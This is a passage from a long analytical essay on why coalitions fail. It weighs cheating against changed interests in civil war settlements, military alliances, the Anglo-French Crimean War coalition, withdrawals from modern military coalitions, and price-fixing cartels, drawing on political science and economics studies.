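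Walter's examples include Uganda, where the government and the rebels agreed in December 1985 to share power and form a joint army. Britain and Canada declined to join the planned peacekeeping force, and the parties never carried out the agreement. But these events fit the objection equally well, since Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the agreement to fail. Twenty years after Walter's article, Dwyer (2017) noted in *Window for Peace* that nobody had systematically studied the process behind such guarantees.

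Evidence on peacekeeping suggests a bias in the other direction. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, looked at 115 cases since 1944 in which a civil war had stopped. Fighting resumed in 42 percent of the cases without peacekeepers and 39 percent of those with them. This comparison probably understates the effect of peacekeeping, because peace tends to last longest after one side has won outright, and the United Nations seldom sends peacekeepers after such victories. Among wars since the Cold War that ended with no clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and 8 of 23 with them.

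Fortna also cites Gilligan and Stedman, who found that the UN is more likely to intervene in conflicts with many deaths and less likely to intervene where the government has a large army. Other studies had found that deadlier civil wars are more likely to start again. Peacekeepers therefore seem to go to the harder cases, so a raw comparison of conflicts with and without them understates their effect. After trying to control for such differences, Fortna concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to lasting peace. Legatis (2011) reports in *Q&A*, an interview with Fortna, that peacekeeping halves the risk of renewed war. *Interstate Peacekeeping*, which also examines where peacekeepers go, finds a significant benefit after wars between states.

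Early studies did not all agree. Among those Fortna reviews, one by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild found that peace lasted longer with third-party involvement, while one by Dubey found no significant effect. Doyle and Sambanis found strong benefits from missions with large civilian staffs but none from traditional peacekeeping. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020), a later review of numerous studies, treats the link between peacekeepers and peace as well established, although it acknowledges well-known problems in the research. Whether peacekeepers help enemies reach a settlement in the first place is more doubtful. *Peacekeeping*, an article in a Yale journal, calls the hope that they do more wishful thinking than reality.

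It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from enforcement. Walter argued in 1997 that peacekeepers help to end a war only if they are backed by a promise of force. Fortna's raw figures do not show this, since war resumed after two of eight missions of unarmed observers and after six of 13 missions with a mandate to impose peace by force. The numbers are small, and the forceful missions may have gone to the worst places. Still, *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary, and Nicaragua's settlement of 1989 held with 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers. *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2016) argues that researchers need to look at the number and type of personnel in a mission, as well as whether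 there is a mission.

Light missions might work because they do more than punish cheating. Fortna says in the interview with Legatis that peacekeepers also make peace more rewarding and ease each side's fears about the other's intentions. A binding contract would make that reassurance unnecessary, but it would not supply the rewards.

### When the terms stop fitting

A settlement can also collapse because the parties no longer want what they agreed to. Werner (1999), in *The Precarious Nature of Peace*, studied renewed wars between states and concluded that they resulted more often from attempts to renegotiate the terms than from incentives to cheat. On this account, a settlement reflects the balance of power when it was signed. If the balance changes, the side that gained strength demands more.

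In the earlier example, each side accepts 50 because it expects only 35 from fighting. Suppose that some years after the settlement, the government has grown strong enough to expect 60 from a war, while the rebels expect 10. The government now has a reason to reject the old terms. Both sides would still do better with a new split of 75 to 25 than with a war, but they may disagree about how much power has shifted, or the rebels may fear that the government will soon demand more.

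Most of the failures in Walter's data happened too fast for a gradual change of this sort to explain them. The treaties Walter lists as failures, in Uganda, Laos, Vietnam, Jordan, Greece, China and Chad, all broke down within a year. But disarmament can change the balance within months, and both sides can foresee this when they sign. If fear of that change wrecks the settlement, the failure belongs in the narrow count.

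Slower collapses look more like Werner's account. Sudan's 1972 agreement is a success by Walter's five-year standard, but it collapsed in 1983. Fortna's raw figures include the war that began in Rwanda in 1990, after 26 years of peace. Both power and interests can change over such long periods, so failures like these belong at most in the broad count. Foreign backers are another source of change. Ogutcu Fu argues in *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* that states which intervened in a civil war continue to influence their wartime ally after the agreement. A contract between the government and the rebels would not bind those states.

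Wars of secession also suggest that enforcement is not the whole problem. Only one of the seven separatist wars in Walter's 1997 article ended in a settlement, and that one, in Sudan, kept the country together. If disarming were the only obstacle to peace, dividing the country should be an attractive solution, because both sides could keep their armies. Walter suggests that governments refuse to give up territory because it would make them look weak to other opponents. A guarantor who protected the new border would not remove that worry.

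### What the effect of guarantees implies for the two counts

If an outside guarantee works like a binding contract, the share of failures it prevents is an estimate of the share that missing enforcement causes. This estimate varies widely depending on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Failures without outside help | Failures with it | Reduction in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter: civil wars with negotiations, 1940–90 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 100% |
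| The same wars, if Chad's promised force counts as a guarantee | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 82% |
| Fortna: all civil wars since 1944 | 31 of 74 (42%) | 16 of 41 (39%) | 7% |
| Fortna: wars since the Cold War with no clear winner, UN peacekeepers only | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 30% |

Walter's figures are probably too high, because guarantors may have avoided hopeless cases and because the failures include talks that never produced a settlement. Fortna's raw figures are probably too low, because peacekeepers tend to go to difficult places. The estimate that peacekeeping halves the risk of renewed war lies between them and is meant to correct for this selection. If it is right, about half of the wars that resumed without peacekeepers would not have resumed with them. The true share due to missing enforcement could be higher, since peacekeepers enforce agreements much less reliably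 than a perfect contract would, or lower, since some of what they do is not enforcement.

This figure of about half is closer to the broad count than to the narrow one, because a guarantor who stays in the country deters both a surprise attack on disarmed rebels and an attempt by a government that has grown stronger to reopen the terms. The narrow count must be smaller, though the speed of the collapses in Walter's data suggests that it includes a large share of the settlements that fail early. Neither count covers the 12 of Walter's 29 larger civil wars in which the two sides never negotiated seriously, and we cannot tell from the record how many of them would have reached serious negotiations if a guarantor had been available.

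Missing enforcement probably also matters more in civil wars than in most coalitions. A rebel group that disarms may not survive if the government has lied. States in an alliance keep their own armies, and firms in a cartel can usually cut prices as soon as they catch a partner cheating, so they can risk relying on promises that a rebel group could not.

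## How often do allies break their treaties, and what predicts it?

Military alliances are in one way easier to judge than civil war settlements, because the treaty usually sets out what each member must do and a war shows whether they do it. Yet estimates of how often allies keep their promises range from 23 to 75 percent, mostly because researchers differ on what counts as a promise and what counts as help.

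### Reading the treaties

Researchers who measure reliability start with a list of wars and find the alliances that any of the warring states belonged to. They then check whether the war met each treaty's *casus foederis*, the event that obliges members to act, such as an attack on one of them. If it did, the alliance becomes a case, and the researchers record what the ally did. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) sets out the rules that the main recent datasets share. An ally honours a defence pact if it fights on its partner's side, and violates it if it stays out or fights for the enemy. An ally that promised only neutrality honours the treaty by staying out. One war can produce several cases, because each alliance it triggers counts separately.

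The earliest statistical studies, both from 1980, measured only whether states joined their allies' wars. Sabrosky found that they did so in 27 percent of cases, and Siverson and King in 23 percent. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and many do not require anyone to fight. They compared each ally's conduct with what it had actually promised, and found that allies kept their promises in 74.5 percent of cases between 1816 and 1944.

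Checking what each treaty required can triple the measured rate at which allies keep their promises. As an invented example, suppose 100 states see an ally go to war and 25 join in, for a rate of 25 percent. Of the 75 that stay out, 40 had made promises that did not cover the war, and 20 had promised only neutrality. Dropping the 40 leaves 60 cases. The 25 that fought and the 20 that had promised neutrality all kept their word, so the rate is 45 out of 60, or 75 percent.

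The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization is a real example. The United States had limited its duty under that treaty to cases of communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan against India in 1971. (A separate agreement with Pakistan from 1959 did, according to Storm.)

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, again found that allies kept about 75 percent of their promises, in 143 cases from the same period. But part of the rise in estimates since 1980 reflects promises that are easy to keep, since a state can honor a neutrality or non-aggression pact by doing nothing.

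### The fall after 1945

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied similar rules to the years from 1816 to 2003 and found that allies honoured their treaties only 50 percent of the time, or 41 percent for defence pacts. The drop comes mainly from recent wars. Storm counts 59 of their cases before 1945 and 43 since, and reports that allies honoured only 14 percent of the defence pacts in the later group. These figures imply a rate of about 61 percent for the earlier group. An unpublished paper by Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay also found a lower rate when it included years after 1945. Allies fought alongside their partners 52 percent of the time between 1816 and 1991.

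A rate of 14 percent would make a defence pact close to worthless, but the later cases behind it come from only 20 wars. Ten of those cases come from the Sinai war of 1956 and the Six-Day War of 1967. The Arab League's defence treaty appears seven times, always as a violation. In the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both countries belonged to the same two regional pacts. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann record both pacts as violated, but Storm points out that the United States could not have fought for either country without breaking its promise to the other.

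Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) re-examined the question in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, using updated data and several alternative coding rules. They estimate that members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances whose obligations were triggered by war over two centuries. They also find lower reliability after 1945, particularly among alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases drive the low figure for those alliances.

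| Estimate | Period | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Leeds | 1816–1944 | about 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | about 200 years | about 67% |

Related cases cannot fully explain Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figure, because leaving out all seven Arab League cases raises their rate since 1945 by only two or three percentage points. Their test of what counts as help may matter more. They treat a state as taking part in a war only if it loses at least 100 soldiers or contributes at least 1,000, so they recorded the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War. A later version of the war data they used lists New Zealand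 as a participant, so the pact would count as honored.

Figures that start from a list of wars also leave out some well-known tests of an alliance. A columnist for the news site Semafor contrasts France's conduct in 1914, when it honoured its alliance with Russia, with its conduct in 1938, when it abandoned Czechoslovakia and pressed it to accept Hitler's demands. The figures would not include the 1938 betrayal, because Czechoslovakia gave way and no war followed. They also leave out alliances that deter attack altogether.

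### A disputed violation: the Taiwan Strait in 1958

Storm identifies five cases between 1945 and 2003 in which a war obliged the United States to defend an ally, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann record all five as violations. One is the Second Taiwan Strait Crisis. On 23 August 1958, the People's Republic of China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, two Taiwan-held island groups near its coast, and the shelling then cut off their supplies.

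In a 1954 treaty, the United States and Taiwan each agreed to "act to meet the common danger" if the other came under armed attack. The treaty did not specify how, or how soon. Some analysts conclude that it did not strictly require a military response, but the few detailed legal studies that Storm found tend to conclude that it did. The American commitment covered the offshore islands only if Taiwan's defence depended on them. Storm accepts that it did cover them, because Taiwan had stationed a third of its forces there and senior American officials thought that losing the islands could bring down its government.

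The United States supplied Taiwan with howitzers and air-to-air missiles, and the missiles helped Taiwan's pilots win air battles. American forces escorted Taiwan's supply boats, and the White House drew up plans that included nuclear strikes. By late September the supply crisis was over. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October on condition that the escorts stop. When it resumed shelling later that month, it fired only on odd-numbered days.

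Berkemeier and Fuhrmann record a violation because the United States did not enter the war. Someone who asked whether Taiwan got the protection it had bargained for could just as well record a promise kept. The crisis also barely qualifies as a case, because the war data include only conflicts with at least 500 battle deaths. The shelling of Kinmen killed 489 soldiers, so slightly less fighting elsewhere would have excluded it.

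Even if the United States did violate the treaty, a lack of enforcement is a poor explanation. American officials deliberately kept their commitment vague so that neither China nor Taiwan could be sure what the United States would do and both would hesitate to attack. President Eisenhower was wary of restrictive commitments abroad, and almost all American bilateral defence treaties use the same loose wording. The United States would probably have refused a contract that bound it to fight, in which case the failure belongs in neither count.

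### Bluffing and changed circumstances

Stephen Long, in *A Winning Proposition?*, finds alliance violations puzzling because alliances take resources to maintain and a state that breaks one damages its credibility. Mathematical models of alliances by Morrow, Smith and Fearon therefore predict that states will sign only promises they expect to keep, and that violations will be rare or absent. A violation rate of one in four is lower than the 1980 estimates but higher than these models predict.

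Leeds offered two explanations for why states break alliance treaties. Some may be bluffing when they sign, because breaking the promise will do them little harm. Others sign in good faith and then find that the alliance no longer suits them. The evidence from 1816 to 1944 supports both. Violations were more common when a state's power or its way of making policy had changed since it signed. They were also more common among major powers and non-democracies, which Leeds argues suffer less from breaking their word.

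Long adds that states may look at a partner's record in earlier wars before deciding whether to help. A state that joins a partner that keeps losing is likely to suffer heavily itself, and a partner that fought well when the treaty was signed may have become much less effective since.

### How alliances end

Most alliances end without a war testing them. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) followed 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. By the end of 2001, 260 had ended in one of four ways. The other 44 were still in force or had been replaced by a new treaty with the same main obligations.

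| How the alliance ended | Number | Share of the 260 |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke a major term or withdrew early | 105 | 40% |
| The members agreed on different obligations | 75 | 29% |
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 18% |
| A member lost its independence to an outsider | 33 | 13% |

Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 shows how the categories work. It violated Germany's alliance with Austria, but Austria's alliance with Hungary and Italy ended because Austria no longer had a foreign policy.

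Leeds and Savun compared the risk that alliances of the same age would end early, through violation or renegotiation. The risk was 88 percent higher if either member's share of world power had changed by more than a tenth since signing. A substantial change in either member's political institutions raised it by 53 percent. A fall of more than 30 percent in external threat raised it by 62 percent, although that result depends on where they set the threshold. The risk was 226 percent higher if a member had formed a new alliance with another state, but Leeds and Savun consider this figure misleading because a state that is already unhappy with its ally has a reason to look for a new one.

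If a lack of enforcement causes most violations, features that give members more to lose from a breach should prevent many of them. The evidence on this is mixed. When a treaty also covered other matters, such as trade or borders, the risk of violation was 62 percent lower. This fits the prediction, though states with more in common may also sign broader treaties. Formal ratification made no clear difference to violations, but it did make renegotiation less likely. Treaties that required close military cooperation in peacetime, such as joint commands and shared bases, ended in violation more often, contrary to what Leeds and Savun had expected. They suggest that some of these alliances collapsed early in quarrels over the cooperation itself. Wary partners may also be more likely to insist on such arrangements.

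Flexibility had a clearer effect. Alliances with a fixed term or set conditions for ending had a 168 percent higher risk of ending in renegotiation. Their members could adjust the terms when circumstances changed, without breaking them.

### Are democracies more reliable?

Voters can remove a leader who breaks a treaty. If they do so often enough, elections partly take the place of a binding contract, and democracies should be more reliable allies.

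Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies last longer. Leeds and Savun object that duration is a poor measure of reliability, since the alliances in their data that achieved their purpose lasted the shortest time on average. They still found that alliances between democracies had a 55 percent lower risk of violation, but only 7 percent of the alliances they studied, about 21, were of this kind.

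Gartzke and Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in 2004. In their data, democracies were less likely than other states to intervene on an ally's behalf. They argued that states write their promises into treaties when they doubt that an informal understanding would hold, so an alliance is a sign of a commitment problem. Such doubts should be especially strong about democracies, where majorities shift and interest groups pull policy in different directions.

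Part of the disagreement may arise because some studies measure whether allies intervened, not whether they broke their promises. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds studied alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003 and found that democracies allied to each other more often promise only to consult in a crisis, and that their defence pacts more often limit the conditions under which members must fight. A democracy that stays out of a war may therefore be doing all that its treaty requires.

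Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, attribute reliability to a state's geopolitical situation and its opportunities to back out, and doubt that domestic institutions matter much. They point to Poland, which raised its military budget by 60 percent after Russia invaded Ukraine even though President Biden had pledged to defend all NATO territory. The example is weak evidence, because a country with a newly aggressive neighbour has reason to rearm however much it trusts its allies. But if their wider analysis is right, elections do little to make democracies keep their promises, and democracies have kept them mainly because they seldom had much reason or opportunity to break them.

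### Alliances in the narrow and broad counts

A defence pact works much like insurance, which makes it awkward to sort violations into the narrow and broad counts. Suppose two states know that an enemy will attack one of them, and each has an even chance of being the victim. Help would leave the victim 10 better off and the other state 4 worse off. Before the attack, a binding pact is worth an average of 3 to each state, half of 10 minus half of 4. Afterwards, the state that escaped would rather have no pact, so if it stays out, the failure belongs only in the broad count. But if it expects to need its ally again, and values that future protection at more than 4, it still prefers the pact. Staying out is then cheating, and the failure belongs in the narrow count as well.

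Kenya may be an example of such cheating. It had a defence pact with Ethiopia but did not actively take part in Ethiopia's war with Somalia in 1977–78. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann record a violation, while Leeds and Savun treat the alliance as continuing because the two governments reaffirmed it after the war. Both governments evidently still valued the pact, so either Kenya cheated on terms it wanted to keep, or Ethiopia did not consider Kenya's absence a breach, in which case no commitment failed. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann record another violation of the same pact in Ethiopia's war with Eritrea two decades later.

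Leeds and Savun's figures for alliances between two states put an upper limit on the broad count. If both violations and losses of independence count as failures, 105 of the 138 failures (76 percent) were violations. In the other 33, an outsider ended a member's independence, which a contract between the allies could not have prevented.

Changed circumstances probably lie behind many of the 105. If shifts in power raise the risk of an early end by 88 percent, they account for about 47 percent (88 of every 188) of the early endings among alliances whose members' power had shifted. That estimate is only a rough guide because it covers renegotiations as well as violations, but it suggests that the narrow count is well below the ceiling.

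The number of these violations that belong in the broad count depends on whether the members would have accepted a truly binding treaty at the start. They had all signed a promise that was still in force when one of them broke it, but a state may sign partly because it can break its promise later. A bluffing state would have refused a binding treaty. Other states might have promised less, as the democracies did, and some of the 105 violations would then not have occurred because the ally would never have promised to help.

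## Why do states abandon partners in the middle of a war?

An ally that honours its treaty and joins a war can still leave before the war ends. In *Exiting the Coalition* (2016), the political scientist Alex Weisiger counts a state as abandoning its partners if it stops organised fighting when they want it to continue. A state whose army collapses does not count, because it has not chosen to stop. The two cases can be hard to distinguish. When Russia signed a separate peace at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918, leaving France and Britain to fight on, its government wanted to stop, but its army was also falling apart.

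About 20 percent of the states that fought in coalitions in interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 abandoned their partners. The figure excludes allies that never joined the fighting. Some of the states it covers may have had no treaty to break, because states with no prior commitments to each other can form a coalition once a war begins (Morey 2018).

Weisiger found that states were more likely to leave a coalition if they fought on a separate front or had recently suffered losses. A state with its own front can stop fighting without pulling its troops out of a shared line, and its partners may not see how close it is to stopping. It can also offer the enemy more in return for peace, because the enemy could then move its troops from that front to another. But states often have separate fronts because they are fighting for different things, such as territory on their own borders. The finding about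 separate fronts is therefore consistent with diverging aims as well as distrust.

### The race to settle

Recent losses are just as ambiguous. Suppose A and B are fighting a common enemy. The first to make a separate peace gets terms worth 4, because the enemy wants to be rid of one opponent, and the partner left behind gets nothing. If both ask for peace at once, the enemy has no reason to offer generous terms, and each gets 2.

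Early in the war, fighting on together is worth 6 to each partner. This is a stag hunt, and A will stay if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to stay. Some lost battles then reduce the value of fighting on together to 5. Both still prefer that to any separate peace, but A now has to be at least two-thirds sure that B will stay. Defeats can therefore break a coalition just because the partners fear that each other will leave.

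If further defeats reduce the value of both staying to 3, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both states leave and get 2, although both would have preferred to stay and get 3, so the failure belongs in the narrow count.

Suppose instead that only A suffers the losses. A would lose 3 by fighting on, while B still expects to gain 6. Together they would get 3 from continuing and 4 from settling, so B cannot compensate A enough to make continuing worthwhile for both. A's interests have changed, and the failure belongs at most in the broad count. A historian would see much the same thing in all these cases, a lost battle followed by a separate peace.

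The enemy can also start the race without winning a battle, by offering one member a concession that it denies the other. Political scientists call this a wedge strategy. If fighting on together is still worth 6 to each, an offer of 7 tempts A to leave. B stands to lose everything and could outbid the enemy by promising A 2 from its own share after the victory, but A has to believe that B will pay. If it does not, a commitment problem has broken the coalition. (A has to trust the enemy's promise too, which is harder if the enemy will be stronger once it has dealt with B.)

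### How France brought the Crimean War to an end

Coalitions can also break up when they are winning. Min (2022), in *Speaking with one voice*, argues that members' willingness to negotiate depends on how evenly they share the military burden and on success and failure in battle. In Min's extension of the stag hunt, hunters who have surrounded the stag may race each other to kill it and take the best meat. One of Min's cases is the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which Britain and France fought Russia on behalf of Turkey.

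Britain and France shared few aims beyond keeping Turkey intact. According to Lambert, in *The Anglo-French Crimean War Coalition, 1854–1856*, Britain wanted to reduce Russian power around the world and destroy Russia's fleets and naval bases. France wanted quick military prestige that it could turn into diplomatic influence in Europe. Both assumed that Russia would give in once they destroyed the naval base at Sevastopol and perhaps some Baltic ports.

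The UK Parliament's record of the *Convention between Great Britain and France, relative to Military Aid* dates the agreement to 10 April 1854. According to The Spectator's summary that month, the two governments would combine their forces, seek no exclusive advantage, and tell each other about any separate proposal to end the war before accepting it. Each had to consult the other before making peace but did not need the other's consent. Turkey, by contrast, promised to make no treaty with Russia without British and French consent, according to a press report of the time, *The Anglo-French and Turkish Treaty*, in Papers Past.

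Sevastopol fell in September 1855, after French troops took the fort that was key to its defence. France had its victory, but Britain's last major action had been a failed assault on another fort, the Redan. Britain wanted a further campaign in which the navy would destroy the base at Kronstadt and threaten St Petersburg, but its army in the Crimea had only 40,000 men, a sixth of the French force. In mid-October the French emperor, Napoleon III, worked out compromise peace terms with neutral Austria, and the two governments pressed Britain to accept them.

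Queen Victoria's letters (available on Project Gutenberg) show how British leaders responded. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, announced that Britain would fight on without France rather than accept a bad peace. Privately, the Queen thought that if Napoleon was determined to stop fighting on a large scale, Britain would have to follow. She wrote on 19 November that refusing the plan might lead France to back out of the war, "which would leave us in a miserable position". Britain did win some changes, including moving the clause that neutralised the Black Sea from a supplementary treaty to the main one. Austria sent the terms to Russia as an ultimatum in December.

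Russia at first accepted everything except a new border in Bessarabia and some unspecified further conditions, and that was enough to divide the partners. On 14 January 1856 Napoleon wrote to the Queen that he dreaded what the French public would say if he spent more money and lives on a few moors in Bessarabia when France had already achieved the real aim of the war. The next day the Queen told her foreign secretary that she could not wish for peace yet, because she could not bear the attack on the Redan to be her army's last action. She also feared that a Russian negotiator would soon discover the French were ready to grant anything. To hide the split, Napoleon was telling the people around him that the war must go on, and she encouraged him to keep saying so.

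Palmerston suspected that the emperor was exaggerating his difficulties. He pointed out on 17 January that the French government had just publicly stated that it held £21 million in reserve for a spring campaign. Private information was therefore part of the dispute, since France had reason to overstate how badly it needed peace, and Britain to overstate its readiness to fight alone. News arrived the same day that Russia had accepted the whole ultimatum. Lambert attributes the tsar's decision both to the prospect of worse defeats and to reassurance that France would restrain British demands.

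The peace followed in March. James, in *Allies in Disarray*, calls the outcome an apparent absurdity because Britain settled on a naval attack that was almost certain to succeed, then within two weeks agreed to an armistice that gave it almost none of its declared aims. The Queen, however, had called the terms "very favourable to us" in November.

### Would a binding contract have kept France fighting?

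France and Britain signed the same peace, so France did not abandon Britain by Weisiger's definition. But the possibility that France would leave was enough to make Britain agree to peace. A count of abandonments misses cases like this, so the 20 percent figure understates how often a coalition's war ends because one member wants to stop.

France did not clearly cheat either. It negotiated secretly with Austria, which strained the spirit of the convention, but it presented the plan to Britain before accepting it. Perfectly enforcing the promise to consult would have changed little, so the case does not belong in the narrow count.

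The broad count depends on whether France would have signed a stronger promise in 1854, such as a promise to fight until both governments agreed to stop. It might have, since both countries expected a short war and the promise would have seemed easy to keep. But such a clause would have given each partner a veto over peace, and Britain had reasons to refuse. It preferred temporary coalitions with limited aims, distrusted France throughout, and, as Lambert notes, would have suffered from Napoleon's plans to redraw the map of Europe. The partners also had not agreed on war aims that they could write into a contract. Conflicting interests explain the end of this coalition better than the lack of enforcement does. Palmerston wrote that, given the two countries' different interests, it was surprising that the alliance had lasted so long.

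By one standard the coalition succeeded, because its shared purpose was to preserve Turkey and the peace treaty guaranteed Turkey's integrity. Sardinia, the least powerful partner, did worst. It had joined the convention in January 1855, hoping for support against Austria, and its chief minister, Count Cavour, complained that peace on Austria's terms would leave it with nothing.

### New leaders, elections and distant wars

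In most coalition operations since 1945, few members have risked their survival, so the race to escape defeat explains less about these operations. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, studied 43 of them. They excluded very small contingents and the leading state in each operation, which has the strongest reason to complete it. Of the remaining 143 troop contributions, 19 (13 percent) ended in defection, meaning that a country withdrew its troops, or changed what they were doing, before the leading state did and in disagreement with it.

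A change of political leader raised the likelihood of defection by about 10 percentage points. Pilster and colleagues suggest three reasons. New leaders may want different things, and they may judge the war's progress more objectively because they have no past decision to defend. Their predecessors may also have wanted to leave but stayed because supporters at home or allies abroad would have punished them.

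The first reason is a change of interests, but the third concerns enforcement. If a leader keeps a promise because breaking it would ruin their own reputation, the promise weakens when that leader leaves office. The data cannot separate these reasons because they include only two democracies that withdrew after a change in the governing coalition, Ireland from Cyprus in the 1970s and Italy from Lebanon in the 1980s.

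A country's stake in the operation seems to have mattered more than who led the country. Defection was about 24 percentage points more likely when the operation neither supported nor opposed the local government, and about 47 points more likely when it intervened in a domestic dispute. Pilster and colleagues reason that neutral missions bring fewer tangible benefits and that interventions in domestic disputes have less legitimacy, so partners lose less by leaving. Partners geographically close to the leading state were also more likely to defect, possibly because neighbours have more to quarrel about. Rwanda and Uganda invaded Congo together in August 1998 to overthrow its government, and a year later their troops were fighting each other over rival rebel factions and zones of influence.

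Democratic institutions might hold a coalition together. Choi argues in *The Power of Democratic Cooperation* that democratic allies are more likely to win wars, partly because of veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a government needs to change its policy. A leader who needs such consent should also find it harder to leave a war abruptly. Democracies were less likely to defect in Pilster and colleagues' data, but their fullest model suggests that most of this difference disappears where a country held a national election during the operation and kept the same leader. That result is fragile because the model uses 14 explanatory variables to explain only 19 defections.

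During the Iraq War, democratic leaders who inherited the war were about as likely to announce an early withdrawal as those who had taken their countries into it. Between 2003 and 2008, 51 leaders governed the 29 democracies that had troops in Iraq, and 18 of them announced an early withdrawal. These included eight of the 22 who had inherited the war (36 percent) and 10 of the 29 who had entered it (34 percent). The best-known withdrawal did follow a change of leader. José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero won Spain's election in March 2004 and brought home 1,300 soldiers within two months, as he had promised in the campaign. An earlier study by Tago of withdrawals up to 2006 also found no clear effect of new leaders, although countries were more likely to leave in election months. Of the 18 leaders who announced an early withdrawal, only two did so in the two months before a national election.

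A partner can also stop fighting while keeping some troops in the country. In 2012 the new French president, François Hollande, withdrew France's combat troops from Afghanistan about two years before the planned handover to Afghan forces. Some French soldiers remained, with orders not to fight. McInnis's *How and Why States Defect from Contemporary Military Coalitions* examines the strategies states use to defect and stresses the role of alliance politics. A state that values its wider alliance with the United States has reason to withdraw quietly rather than break openly.

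The result of the binding-contract test for Spain depends on whether the party to the contract is the government or the public. The outgoing prime minister, José María Aznar, might have accepted a contract that kept Spanish troops in Iraq until the operation ended. That contract would have kept Spain in the coalition by binding a successor whom voters had elected to withdraw the troops. If the party is the government of 2003, the withdrawal belongs in the broad count. If it is the Spanish public, there was probably never a deal to enforce, because most Spaniards opposed the war from the start.

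Some partners deal with such differences before the fighting begins. In *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies*, Wolford describes how coalition members can demand limits on an operation as a condition of taking part, and argues that such partners can be worth having even though they weaken the threat to the enemy. A partner that has promised only a limited effort has less reason to abandon the others later.

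## What ended price-fixing cartels: cheating, bargaining or new competitors?

A price-fixing cartel is a coalition of rival firms that agree to keep prices up, usually by limiting how much each one sells or dividing up the customers. If cheating destroys any coalitions, it should destroy cartels, because all the members want higher profits, each can earn more by breaking the agreement, and the international cartels in most of the studies below could not take a member that cheated to court.

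### Secret price cuts

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats cheating as the central problem of collusion. A member that secretly undercuts the agreed price takes customers from its partners while they keep the price high. Every cartel therefore has to enforce its agreement, mostly by finding out who is cutting prices. Once the others know, they match the cut, and it is no longer profitable.

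A cartel member that secretly cuts prices is least likely to be caught if it sells to a few large customers. Suppose each secret price cut has a 1 percent chance of reaching a rival. If a firm offers the cut to 100 customers, the chance that a rival hears of at least one is 63 percent, and with 1,000 customers discovery is almost certain. If no rival hears of the cuts, the other members have to infer cheating from the customers they lose, but they also lose some by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose about 15 rounds in 50 may blame bad luck for 20 losses, but has reason to suspect an unfair die after 400 losses in 1,000 rounds.

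Stigler thought that cartel members could remove the incentive to cheat by fixing market shares, inspecting each other's output and compensating each other for departures from the quotas. He also warned that price-cutting destroys cartels less often than the record suggests, because cartels that avoid it are less likely to be reported or detected. Many economists nonetheless concluded from his article that cartels are bound to collapse.

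The evidence on whether large buyers break up cartels is mixed. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow 2006), a survey of cartel research, cites a study in which legal American export cartels broke up sooner when they sold to larger buyers. But the citric acid cartel of the 1990s sold to Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble, and neither seems to have tried to break it. Some large buyers may not mind a cartel that gives them a discount their smaller competitors don't get.

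### When cheating does not pay

Firms that meet in the same market year after year can deter cheating without a court, because a cheat loses its share of future profits. Suppose *n* equal firms share a monopoly profit of *Π* in each period. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of *Π* for one period, after which the cartel collapses and nobody earns anything extra. With the discount factor *δ* that appeared in Powell's condition, keeping the agreement pays if

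(*Π*/*n*) × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) ≥ *Π*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

If five firms share 100 a year equally, each gets 20, and the condition requires *δ* to be at least 0.8. If *δ* is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 to each firm and cheating is worth 100, so no firm cheats. If *δ* is 0.7, keeping the agreement is worth about 67, so every firm cheats.

The result also depends on how fast the others react. If *δ* is 0.9 and a cheating member can hold the whole market for two years, cheating brings in 100 + 90 = 190, less than the 200 from staying in the cartel. A third year raises this to 271, and the cartel fails. Monitoring helps the cartel by shortening the time before the others react.

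The condition implies that cartels with more members will be less stable, because each member has a smaller share to lose. Studies have not found this. In one American sample, 52 percent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of larger ones. A likely reason is that large cartels usually have a trade association to run them.

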